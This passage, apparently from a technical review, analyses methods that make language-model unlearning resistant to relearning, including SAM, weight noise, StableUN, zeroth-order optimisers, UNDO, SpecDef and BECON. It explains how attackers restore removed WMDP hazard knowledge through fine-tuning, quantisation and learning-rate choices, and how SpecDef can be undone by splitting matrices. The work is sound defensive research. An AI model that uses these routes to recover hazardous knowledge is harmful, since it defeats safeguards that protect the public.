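where $\gamma$ sets its strength. Its gradient is $g + \gamma H \hat g$, with $\hat g$ the gradient scaled to length one. SAM's second gradient is approximately $g + \rho H \hat g$, so for $\gamma = \rho$ the two methods take nearly the same step. In the two-weight model both give $(3.6, 4)$. SAM gets there with a second ordinary gradient, whereas the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which uses more memory because the software has to keep the whole gradient calculation. SAM also measures the gradient a distance $\rho$ away, so it picks up changes in curvature along that short path that the penalty misses.

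The curvature penalty compares the gradient at two nearby points. For a small distance $\mu$ and a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta + \mu v) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \approx \mu H v,$$

and the method adds a penalty that grows with the length of this difference. With $v$ along the gradient and $\mu = 0.01$, the difference in the two-weight model is $(0.6, 0)$. On a perfectly straight ramp it would be zero, however steep the ramp. The finite difference avoids building the Hessian, which for seven billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, but training on the penalty still means differentiating through gradients.

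Weight averaging leaves the loss alone. From some point in training on (step 100 for Fan and colleagues), it keeps a running mean of the weights,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n \bar\theta + \theta}{n + 1},$$

with $n$ the number of earlier points in the mean, and returns $\bar\theta$ as the finished model. Training on small batches tends to bounce the weights from one side of a valley to the other, and the mean of points on opposite sides lies near the floor. If the forget loss is $50x^2$ along one weight and training alternates between $x = 0.1$ and $x = -0.1$, the loss is 0.5 at both points and zero at their average. This selects a more central point in whatever valley training has found. It gives training no reason to look for a wider one.

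| Method | Approximate addition to the forget loss | Extra work per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | $\rho \lVert g \rVert$ | A second forget gradient, computed after the first |
| Randomised smoothing, three samples | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ | Two more forget gradients, which can run in parallel |
| Gradient penalty | $\gamma \lVert g \rVert$ | Differentiating one gradient |
| Curvature penalty | A penalty on the size of $\mu H v$ | A second forget gradient, and differentiating both |
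| Weight averaging | None | Updating a stored copy of the trained weights |

### Why random noise seldom points towards an attack

Two weights are too few to show the main weakness of random noise. Let $a$ be a vector of length one in the direction that an attacker's fine-tuning will move the weights. The part of the noise that lies along $a$ is $\sum_i a_i \delta_i$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2 = \sigma^2$, so its typical size is $\sigma$ regardless of how many weights the model has. The length of the whole noise vector, however, grows with the number of weights $d$ and is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The share that lies along the attack is therefore about

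$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For seven billion weights, this fraction is one part in 84,000. If unlearning trains only three of 32 layers, or about 650 million weights, the fraction is still only one part in 26,000.

Noise with a total length of 0.01 would move a seven-billion-weight model about 0.00000012 in the attacker's direction. To move the model 0.01 in that direction, the noise on each weight would need a typical size of 0.01, giving a total length of about 840. In many language models, 0.01 is fairly close to the size of an ordinary weight, so noise that large would ruin the model.

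The same gap appears at a minimum of the forget loss, where the gradient is zero and only curvature matters. The worst perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho^2/2$ times the *largest* curvature. Random noise of the same typical length ($\sigma^2 = \rho^2/d$) raises it by $\rho^2/2$ times the *average* curvature. If a hundred directions have a curvature of 100 and the other seven billion are flat, the largest curvature is 100 and the average is about 0.0000014. The hundred sharp directions would have little effect on how much the noise raises the loss, even if they were the ones that restore the forgotten knowledge.

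Random noise has the advantage of not requiring a guess about the direction of the attack. SAM computes its direction from a batch of forget data, but someone who fine-tunes on school mathematics may move the weights in a different direction. Randomised smoothing made unlearning harder to reverse in experiments by Fan and colleagues, so the geometry can't be the full explanation. The geometry still suggests that small noise is a poor approximation of a determined attacker.

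### StableUN: several probes in one step

Since each kind of perturbation misses something, an obvious move is to combine them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, do this with a method named StableUN, which wraps around an existing unlearning method such as gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. One training step goes as follows:

1. On a temporary copy of the model, take one ordinary forgetting step, $\theta_\tau = \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_f(\theta)$.
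2. Draw two perturbations at random from a pool of four and apply each to the temporary copy. Average the forget loss over the two perturbed models.
3. Average the retain loss of the temporary copy over five small batches.
4. Compute a forgetting gradient $g_f$ from half the original forget loss plus the loss from line 2, and a remembering gradient $g_r$ from the other half plus the loss from line 3. Both added losses carry a coefficient of 0.5.
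5. If the two gradients conflict, remove the conflicting part of $g_f$. Then use the sum of the two to update the original weights.

The pool contains SAM's worst-case perturbation, Gaussian noise, a step along the gradient whose length is not fixed, and the average of the last five checkpoints.

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a step that lowers one objective raises the other. Suppose $g_f = (1, 2)$ and $g_r = (1, -1)$, whose inner product is $-1$. Line 5 subtracts the part of $g_f$ that points against $g_r$:

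$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r = (1, 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (1.5, 1.5).$$

The result is at right angles to $g_r$, so a small step along it barely changes the remembering objective. The remembering gradient stays intact, so remembering takes priority when it conflicts with forgetting.

Wu and colleagues added StableUN to five unlearning methods and attacked the models by fine-tuning on 20, 40 or 80 forget examples. They report that robustness improved by an average of 14.55 percent on WMDP's biology questions and 10.07 percent on its cybersecurity questions. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, relearning raised verbatim recall from zero to 43.8 in an NPO model, and to 15.2 in the version with StableUN. On the BBC news part, StableUN cut the NPO model's recovered verbatim recall from 46.7 to 21.5 but didn't lower its knowledge score after the attack,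 which was 50.2 without StableUN and 50.8 with it. The main experiments compare each method only with and without StableUN, so they don't show whether StableUN beats SAM.

An ablation on the cybersecurity questions shows why general ability has to be measured alongside robustness. A gradient-ascent model regained 9.91 points of accuracy after relearning on 40 examples. With the perturbed forget loss but not the retain feedback, it regained only 0.16 points, but its MMLU score had fallen from 37.5 to 25.5, the level of random guessing. A model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject will look robust on a multiple-choice test. The full method provides better evidence of robustness because the model regained only 0.12 points and still scored 36.6 on MMLU, close to plain gradient ascent. For NPO, the full method cut the regained accuracy from 4.98 to 1.23 points and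 lowered the MMLU score by 1.4 points.

Removing the projection in line 5 and just adding the two gradients lowered MMLU by 4.6 points with one base method and 1.9 with another. Without the projection, one model regained slightly less in relearning and the other slightly more, so the projection seems to help mainly with general ability.

It is less clear that the perturbations explain the robustness, because they are tiny in the published settings. The SAM-type perturbation has a length of $10^{-7}$, a hundred thousand times shorter than the radius of 0.01 in the examples above. Even if the forget loss has a gradient of length 100, a shift of this size changes the loss by only 0.00001. Gaussian noise typically shifts each weight by $10^{-7}$, so its total length is much greater, but its component along any one attack direction is still about $10^{-7}$. Only the average of past checkpoints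 can easily be further from the current weights.

Most of the probes therefore measure the forget loss at almost the same weights, those of the temporary copy from line 1. The benefit may come largely from looking one forgetting step ahead and applying an extra forget gradient there. The ablation removes both this look-ahead and the perturbations, so it can't separate their effects. A run that kept the look-ahead and removed only the perturbations could separate them.

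*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan et al., 2026) describes a later method, PRISM, that also tries to reconcile forgetting with retention while smoothing the loss in weight space. A separate stage works on the model's activations, using a robustly trained probe (a small classifier that reads them) to defend against jailbreaks. Yan et al. report that PRISM outperforms leading baselines under several attacks on WMDP and MUSE.

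### Cruder optimisers

All the methods so far change the forget loss or the point at which training measures it. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the same loss and changed the optimiser, the rule that turns a loss into weight updates. They rank optimisers by how much information each uses. Sophia ranks highest because it uses estimates of curvature as well as gradients. Adam, the standard choice, is next and uses gradients. Versions that compress the update to 8 bits per weight, or to a single bit that keeps only the sign, rank below Adam. Zeroth-order optimisers rank lowest because they never compute a gradient and use only loss values.

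A zeroth-order optimiser estimates the gradient by trying out random directions. For each direction $u_i$ it measures the loss a short distance $\mu$ ahead and the same distance behind:

$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\; u_i.$$

The fraction is the slope along $u_i$. In the two-weight model with gradient $(3, 4)$, the slope along $(0.8, 0.6)$ is 4.8, so the estimate is $(3.84, 2.88)$. A direction at right angles to the gradient gives an estimate of zero. The average over all directions is $(1.5, 2)$, which has the same direction as the gradient but half its length. With $d$ weights, the average is $d$ times too short, but an optimiser that rescales its steps can correct for this. In a model with billions of weights, a single random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so each step is almost entirely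 random.

This estimate is closely related to randomised smoothing because, on average, it follows the gradient of the smoothed loss $\mathbb{E}_u f(\theta + \mu u)$ rather than that of $f$. A developer who switches to a zeroth-order optimiser therefore trains on a noise-averaged forget loss without redesigning the loss.

Lang and colleagues tested the unlearned models with a relearning attack of 100 fine-tuning steps on forget data, and with 4-bit quantisation, a common way to save memory by rounding every weight to one of 16 values. Quantisation can bring back forgotten text, even though it isn't an attack. If unlearning has moved a weight by less than the gap between two neighbouring values, rounding may send it to the same value as the original weight.

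The table gives their results for NPO on the Harry Potter books. Higher scores are better in the last two columns and worse in the others.

| Optimiser or method | Verbatim recall, before → after quantisation | Knowledge of the books, before → after relearning | Retain-set knowledge before relearning | Retain-set knowledge after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
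| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| signSGD (1-bit) | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| signAdam (1-bit) | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 | 46.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

The hybrid in the last row alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps, ending with zeroth-order steps. Adam accounts for most of the forgetting, since the zeroth-order optimiser alone leaves much knowledge behind. Changing how often the two alternate made little difference, but giving Adam twice as many steps as the zeroth-order optimiser weakened robustness.

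The model in the table's best row still had a knowledge score of zero after a hundred steps of training on the Harry Potter books, but it could do little beyond answering questions about its retain set. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday situation, its score fell from 50.0 to 28.4. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, it fell from 37.3 to 23.5. Both tests usually offer four options, so guessing gives about 25. NPO with Adam did nearly as badly (31.0 and 27.3), so the hybrid optimiser didn't cause most of the damage.

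In the zeroth-order row, training on the books lowered the model's knowledge of them from 23.9 to 16.4 and its retain-set knowledge from 36.6 to 21.1. Even the original model lost a third of its score under the same attack. Fine-tuning evidently harmed these models as well as teaching them, and some of the low scores after relearning probably reflect that harm.

The hybrid's advantage was smaller elsewhere. With NPO on BBC news, the knowledge score after relearning was 50.0 for the Adam model and 32.0 for the hybrid, and verbatim recall after quantisation was 34.0 for Adam and 8.4 for the hybrid. With gradient difference, relearning raised the knowledge score from 25.7 to 40.0 for the hybrid and from 30.9 to 48.2 for Adam. On WMDP, with 40 forget examples as attack data, the hybrid resisted relearning better than SAM, and the pure zeroth-order optimiser did best in the longest attacks. How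 much general ability the WMDP models lost depended on the unlearning method. The original model averaged 53.3 over three tests. With RMU, the average fell to 48.9 under the hybrid and 41.5 under the zeroth-order optimiser. With NPO, it fell to 35.9 under the hybrid and 33.1 under Adam.

Lang and colleagues suggest that worse gradient information helps because an optimiser that tolerates noise in its updates ends up at weights that tolerate noise too. For 1-bit updates this link is loose, because the rounding applies to the updates and not to the finished weights. Zeroth-order updates have a more precise connection with randomised smoothing, but smoothing can't fully explain their benefit. Ordinary gradient training on a noise-averaged loss has much the same objective, and in the table it recovered more under relearning than the zeroth-order optimiser did.

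They propose that zeroth-order training leads to a different basin of the landscape. To test this, they interpolated linearly between two unlearned models, $\alpha\theta_1 + (1 - \alpha)\theta_2$, and measured forgetting along the way. The scores stayed stable between the Adam model and the 1-bit models, but not between the Adam model and the zeroth-order model. This is good evidence of a separate basin, but it doesn't show that the basin is flatter.

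A simpler possibility is that the more robust models moved further from the original weights. On the Harry Potter books, the gradient-based runs lasted one pass through the data with learning rates of at most 0.00001, while the zeroth-order and hybrid runs lasted up to 1,000 steps with rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. On WMDP, the gradient-based runs lasted 150 steps and the others up to 400. Earlier work cited by Lang and colleagues found that a larger learning rate alone makes unlearning survive quantisation better. Comparing optimisers at equal distance from the original weights would separate the two explanations.

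NPO took 18.1 minutes to unlearn the books with randomised smoothing, 18.9 with Adam, 21.9 with the hybrid and 35.9 with SAM. The short time for randomised smoothing suggests that this version drew one noise vector per step instead of the three that Fan and colleagues used.

### Leaving the noise in

SAM and randomised smoothing remove the perturbation once they have used it to compute a gradient. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applies a very large perturbation and leaves it in place. It then repairs the damaged model by distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

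They first tested the limits of training a model's outputs. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also trained an "oracle" on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until the outputs almost matched, which is the best result unlearning can achieve when judged by outputs alone. Yet when they fine-tuned this model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A second model, which started from random weights and imitated the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference came from what the first one's weights still contained from its earlier training. A parallel experiment, with multiplication and division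 as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set, gave the same result.

Developers don't have an oracle, but they can use an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that distilling such a model into a randomly initialised student also made relearning much slower, though the result depends on how good the teacher is. In the arithmetic test, an RMU teacher got 62 percent of retain problems and 6.8 percent of forget problems right. A teacher trained to maximise entropy got 80 percent and 1.3 percent right, and its student was more robust.

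Training a student from scratch is expensive, so their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a network, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a newly initialised network. Distillation then runs until the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's retain performance or has trained on the pretraining data once.

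The perturbation damages the model's hidden Korean ability along with its English, but training on the teacher's outputs repairs only the English because those outputs no longer show any Korean ability to learn from.

Lee and colleagues scored each model's robustness from zero, for the unlearned model without distillation, to one, for a model trained only on filtered data. If relearning brought these two to 90 and 30 percent accuracy on forbidden problems, a model that reached 60 percent would score 0.5. Robustness rose with $\alpha$, as did the compute needed to repair the model. For language, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. In the same tests, SAM did worse under stronger attacks, which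 ran for up to 500 fine-tuning steps.

The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of destruction. Changing $\beta$ had little effect for most values of $\alpha$, and the WMDP test used no noise. In that test, Lee and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$ for Gemma-2-2B, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. The model has about two billion weights, so if a typical weight is 0.02, this moves it a distance of about 220, or 22,000 times SAM's radius of 0.01. Such a change would probably break the model, but UNDO doesn't need the model to work at this point.

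On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration tested, across seven kinds of attack. But it lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 percent on average, and other robust methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well, which they had not done in the small-model experiments. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 percent of the original pretraining corpus. This explanation is plausible but untested. For now the clearest results come from 100-million-weight models. Half of those models' training text was in the language to be removed, whereas dangerous biology makes up a far smaller part of a real model's training.

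### Penalising the pull of other tasks

When a customer undoes unlearning by accident, for instance by training the model on mathematics, smoothing the forget loss does nothing directly about the pull of the mathematics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, address this case. Their method draws on invariant risk minimisation, a technique that looks for a model that is already at an optimum for several datasets at once. In outline, it adds a gradient penalty for each of a set of fine-tuning tasks:

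$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) + \gamma \sum_i \lVert \nabla \ell_i(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on task $i$.

This resembles the gradient penalty of Fan and colleagues, but it applies to a different loss. Their penalty flattens the forget loss so that a change in the weights does less harm, while this one flattens the loss that the customer will minimise, so that fine-tuning changes the weights less. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, reducing the length of the task gradient from 5 to 0.5 reduces the first weight update from 0.05 to 0.005.

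The penalty limits the gradient only at the start of fine-tuning, and the gradient may grow again after a few steps. The penalty can also hinder a customer's fine-tuning. A small gradient is harmless if the model already does the customer's task well, but otherwise it makes the task harder to teach. The penalty also doesn't limit the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set, which a deliberate attacker with forget data would follow.

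## Why should a flat loss landscape slow relearning?

SAM, weight noise and gradient penalties all rely on the assumption that an attacker makes slow progress when starting where the loss is flat. The argument is that smoothing brings the model to a flat minimum of the forget loss. The attacker's prediction loss is roughly the negative of the forget loss, so this minimum is a plateau for the attacker. The gradient there is small, so each fine-tuning step should recover little, and the attack should end before it leaves the plateau.

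A smaller gradient makes the attacker's first step less effective because the step is shorter and each unit of distance lowers the loss by less. Gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so a small step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the square of the slope. At a learning rate of 0.01, a slope of 10 gives a step of length 0.1 and lowers the loss by about 1.0. A slope of 1 gives a step of length 0.01 and lowers the loss by about 0.01, so a slope ten times smaller reduces the first step's effect by a factor of about a hundred.

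Most attackers use Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the gradient so that the length of a step barely depends on the slope. If each step has length 0.1, the loss drops by 1.0 where the slope is 10 and by 0.1 where it is 1, so the defender's advantage per step is tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under plain gradient descent. Flatness helps the defender even less when the attacker has to cross a plateau. To cover a distance of 1 at constant slope, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 needs 10 steps at a slope of 10 and 100 steps at a slope of 1, but an optimiser with fixed steps of 0.1 needs 10 steps in both cases. Against such an attacker, the width of the plateau therefore matters more than its slope.

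Flatness can still slow Adam indirectly. The gradient from a small batch is the average slope plus noise from the particular examples. If the average slope is small enough, the noise dominates and successive steps point in inconsistent directions. This slows relearning only if smoothing shrinks the average slope more than it shrinks the noise.

An attacker using plain gradient descent can also raise the learning rate. Where the slope is 1, a rate of 1 restores the drop of 1.0 if the curvature is low enough. Gradient descent diverges once the rate exceeds two divided by the largest curvature, so the limit is 0.02 at a curvature of 100 and 2 at a curvature of 1. For this reason, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider it unlikely that simply reducing curvature will stop an attacker, though they think a more selective reduction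 might give some resistance.

Their relearning tests on WMDP's biology questions are mostly consistent with this. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models unlearned with NPO, with and without SAM. At a learning rate of 0.000001, neither model got back to 60 percent accuracy in 510 steps, and the SAM model ended at 45.6 percent and the plain NPO model at 50.6. At 0.00001, both passed 60 percent, in 43 steps with SAM and 40 without. At 0.00003, the SAM model took 63 steps and the plain NPO model 46, but the standard deviation for plain NPO was 25 steps.

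### Flat for the defender, steep for the attacker

Under gradient ascent, the forget loss is the negative of the prediction loss, so the two are equally flat. With NPO, the fading factor in the gradient can flatten the forget loss alone. Suppose the factor for some passage has fallen to 0.01 while its prediction loss still has a slope of 10, so the NPO loss has a slope of only 0.1. The curvature of the NPO loss has also shrunk, because every term in its Hessian carries the same factor. The forget loss is then flat by any of the usual measures, but the attacker still starts with a slope of 10 on the prediction loss.

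For long passages, this fading happens early. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor reaches 0.01 when the log-probability of the passage has fallen by about 53. In a passage of 500 tokens, that is 0.106 per token, which makes the average token only 10 percent less probable. The NPO loss is therefore nearly flat when the model has barely begun to forget the text. In a ten-token answer, the same factor would mean a fall of 5.3 per token, which is substantial forgetting.

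SAM corrects this only slightly. It computes the gradient at perturbed weights, where the passage is a little more probable and the factor is a little larger. With a slope of 10 and a radius of 0.01, the log-probability rises by 0.1 and the factor grows by about one percent.

The loss landscape can also be expected to be steep where the prediction loss is high. For a single token, the prediction loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Its derivative with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $-(1 - p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and approaches its steepest value, $-1$, when $p$ is near 0. A plateau at high prediction loss can therefore exist only if changes in the weights hardly affect these scores, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. A high loss doesn't guarantee either condition, so a defender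 has to produce one of them deliberately.

### What a stationary point implies

SAM's approximate objective, $\ell_f + \rho \lVert g \rVert$, has the gradient $g + \rho H v$, where $v$ is the direction of the forget gradient $g$ and $H$ is the Hessian. Fan and colleagues conclude that convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, drives the length of $Hv$ to zero. But setting the gradient to zero gives

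$$g = -\rho\, H v.$$

So $Hv$ equals $-g/\rho$, which is zero only if $g$ is zero, and then $v$ is undefined. If the forget gradient has length 1 and the radius is 0.01, then $Hv$ has length 100. The curvature along the gradient is $-100$, so the slope falls to zero after a step of 0.01 uphill. The simulated attack therefore lands on top of a small bump in the forget loss, where there is no gradient to train on. Many such points are unstable, so training may rarely stay at one, but stationarity alone doesn't rule them out.

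Once training has reached a minimum of the forget loss, the approximate objective does not favour flat minima over sharp ones either. The gradient $g$ is zero at any minimum, so the penalty $\rho \lVert g \rVert$ is also zero, however sharp the minimum is. The exact inner maximum adds more to the loss at sharper minima, but only 0.005 for a curvature of 100 and a radius of 0.01.

The actual algorithm responds more strongly than the objective suggests, because its perturbation always has length $\rho$. Close to a minimum with a curvature of 100, the perturbed gradient still has a length of about 1, so training can't settle there. The continued updates may well move the model towards flatter regions, but that claim is about how training moves and needs a different argument from one about where training stops.

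Unlearning seldom gets near a stationary point of the forget loss. The retain loss opposes the forget loss, so at a stationary point of the combined objective the forget gradient may still be large and balanced by the retain gradient. The runs are also short. Lang and colleagues stopped their gradient-based WMDP runs after 150 steps. We can only know whether SAM has flattened the forget loss in a particular model by measuring it.

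### How far an attack travels

SAM accounts for weight changes up to the perturbation radius, but an attacker can go much further. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker fine-tunes all 7.2 billion weights of a model using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. The first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, so its length can be up to about 0.85, or 85 times a radius of 0.01. Later steps tend to be shorter because gradients from different batches point in different directions, but an attack on 60 examples in batches of four takes 15 steps per pass through the data.

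Length alone exaggerates the mismatch. SAM's perturbation points entirely along the gradient, whereas Adam moves a weight with a tiny gradient about as far as one with a large gradient. The distance that Adam's step covers along the gradient is

$$\eta\, \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is now the attacker's gradient. If the gradient were spread evenly over all the weights, this would be the full 0.85. If it were spread evenly over one weight in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, it would be 0.0085, just inside the radius. Whether the radius is absurdly small or about right for a first step therefore depends on how concentrated the attacker's gradient is.

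Using a radius of 0.85 wouldn't be an easy fix, because SAM finds its perturbation by treating the forget loss as linear, and with a curvature of 100 the slope would change by 85 over that distance. A loss that is flat within a radius of 0.01 may also be flat much farther out, but the training objective doesn't require it.

### The case for more curvature

If low curvature lets an attacker take larger steps, perhaps a defender should raise it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai et al., 2025) develops this idea for models that someone might fine-tune on a harmful task. It uses the condition number $\kappa$, the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. The loss valley is a round bowl when $\kappa$ is 1 and becomes a long, narrow trough as $\kappa$ grows. The attacker has to use a small learning rate because the trough's walls are steep, so progress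 along its nearly level floor is slow.

For a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, a standard result limits the distance to the minimum $\theta^*$ after $t$ steps:

$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2.$$

After 100 steps the factor in front is 0.37 for a condition number of 100, and 0.99 for a condition number of 10,000.

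A defense must slow the harmful task without slowing everything else. Zheng and colleagues analyze this problem for a linear model in which the attacker trains only a final layer on top of fixed features. The attacker's Hessian is then $\theta^\top K \theta$, where $\theta$ is the matrix that computes the features and $K$ measures how much the harmful data vary along each input. Suppose the harmful data have a variation of 4 along the first input and 1 along the second, while the useful data have 1 and 100. Making the second feature ten times smaller divides its curvature by 100. The harmful task's condition number rises from 4 to 400, and the useful task's falls from 100 to 1. If the two datasets varied in the same pattern, no choice of features could raise one condition number while lowering the other. This may be a problem for unlearning, where the forget set might be dangerous virology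 and the retain set ordinary biology, which may vary in similar patterns.

To raise the condition number of a matrix $S$ with $k$ non-zero singular values (for a Hessian, the sizes of its curvatures), they minimise

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k} \lVert S \rVert_F^2 - \frac{1}{2} \sigma_{\min}^2},$$

where $\lVert S \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. For singular values of 2 and 1 this is 1.33, and for 10 and 1 it is 0.04. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on $R$ always raises the condition number, provided that the smallest singular value is unique. They also report that the method worked on two kinds of image network, which their theory doesn't cover.

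Rosati and colleagues raise the largest curvature directly. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, take a model with a single weight, $y = wx$, where $w = 2$ and $x = 1$. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature in $w$ is 1. Replace $w$ with a product $ab$, where $a = 0.001$ and $b = 2{,}000$. The output is still 2, but the curvature in $a$ is $b^2$, or four million, and the highest stable learning rate falls from 2 to 0.0000005.

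SpecDef was applied to five layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, attacks at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ wrecked the model within about a dozen steps instead of restoring the unlearned knowledge. Before the attacks, SpecDef barely changed the model's scores on general benchmarks. It also hinders harmless fine-tuning because it raises the curvature for all data.

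SpecDef offers little security against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can multiply the inserted layer back into the one next to it. Even if the defender hides the change better, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo any defence of this type by splitting each inflated matrix into a product of matrices with smaller singular values. For instance, a singular value of 10,000 can be split into four factors of 10. But the model grows linearly with the number of factors.

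Moderate increases in curvature can even help the attacker. With the Muon optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001, relearning ended at 29 percent accuracy without SpecDef and at 53 percent with SpecDef at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, although the SpecDef runs varied widely. Larger curvature came with larger gradients, which can speed up learning until the steps diverge.

### BECON: a plateau and a large condition number

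*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the condition-number argument. Zheng and colleagues rely on an inequality that gives an upper limit on how far the attacker still has to go. Even if that limit falls slowly, the attacker may do much better than it. A defender needs a *lower* limit, and deriving one reintroduces the gradient into the analysis.

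Write $\Delta_t$ for the gap between the attacker's loss after $t$ steps and its minimum, $g_t$ for the gradient of that loss, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest curvature. If the loss is strongly convex, one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ leaves a gap of at least

$$\Delta_{t+1} \ge \Delta_t - \eta \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\right) \lVert g_t \rVert^2.$$

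At a learning rate of 0.01 the attacker can gain at most about 1.0 from a slope of 10 and 0.01 from a slope of 1, as in the toy case. For $\kappa > 2$ and learning rates from $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ up to the limit of stability, Nguyen and colleagues turn this into

$$\Delta_{t+1} \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^3 \Delta_t - \left(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\,\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right) \lVert g_t \rVert^2,$$

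and apply it repeatedly to cover a whole attack. A large condition number keeps the first term close to the current gap, and small gradients keep the second term from eating into it. Their method, BECON, trains for both.

Strong convexity restricts what such a plateau can look like. It implies that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2 \ge \sigma_{\min}\, \Delta.$$

With a gap of 4 and a gradient of length 0.1, the left side is 0.005, so the smallest curvature is at most 0.00125. A plateau far above the minimum is therefore possible only if the loss hardly curves in some direction. If the largest curvature is 1, the condition number is at least 800, so a plateau in this setting already implies a large condition number. Nguyen and colleagues use the same inequality to answer the worry that a small harmful gradient might mean the model has nearly learned the harmful task. When $\sigma_{\min}$ is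 tiny, a small gradient can occur with a large gap.

The analysis assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have. On a convex loss, the gap can't exceed the slope times the distance to the minimum, so the minimum in this example would have to be at least 40 away. The slope also keeps shrinking along the straight line to the minimum, so the loss never falls steeply after a plateau. But the plateau around a real unlearned model can end in a steep drop, and the original model, which predicted the forget set well, may be much closer than 40. The analysis also assumes gradient descent on all the attack data at once, whereas the attackers in the experiments used small batches and, in the harmful fine-tuning tests, AdamW.

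BECON's plateau term simulates one attack step of length $\rho$ and penalises the resulting fall in the attacker's loss:

$$\ell_H(\theta) - \ell_H\!\left(\theta - \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_H(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_H(\theta) \rVert}\right) \approx \rho\, \lVert \nabla \ell_H(\theta) \rVert.$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the loss on harmful data or, for unlearning, on the forget set. Examples whose losses change most in the simulated step contribute more to the term. The term acts on the loss the attacker will minimise, so it avoids the problem of NPO's fading factor.

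BECON approximates the condition-number terms because computing the full Hessian of a large model is infeasible. It splits each batch into parts and computes the gradient of each part. It then decreases the squared length of the shortest gradient, as a stand-in for the smallest curvature, and increases that of the longest, as a stand-in for the largest. This relies on a known approximation of curvature by products of gradients. In a test on a small model, the smallest curvature of one module fell and the largest rose during training, as intended.

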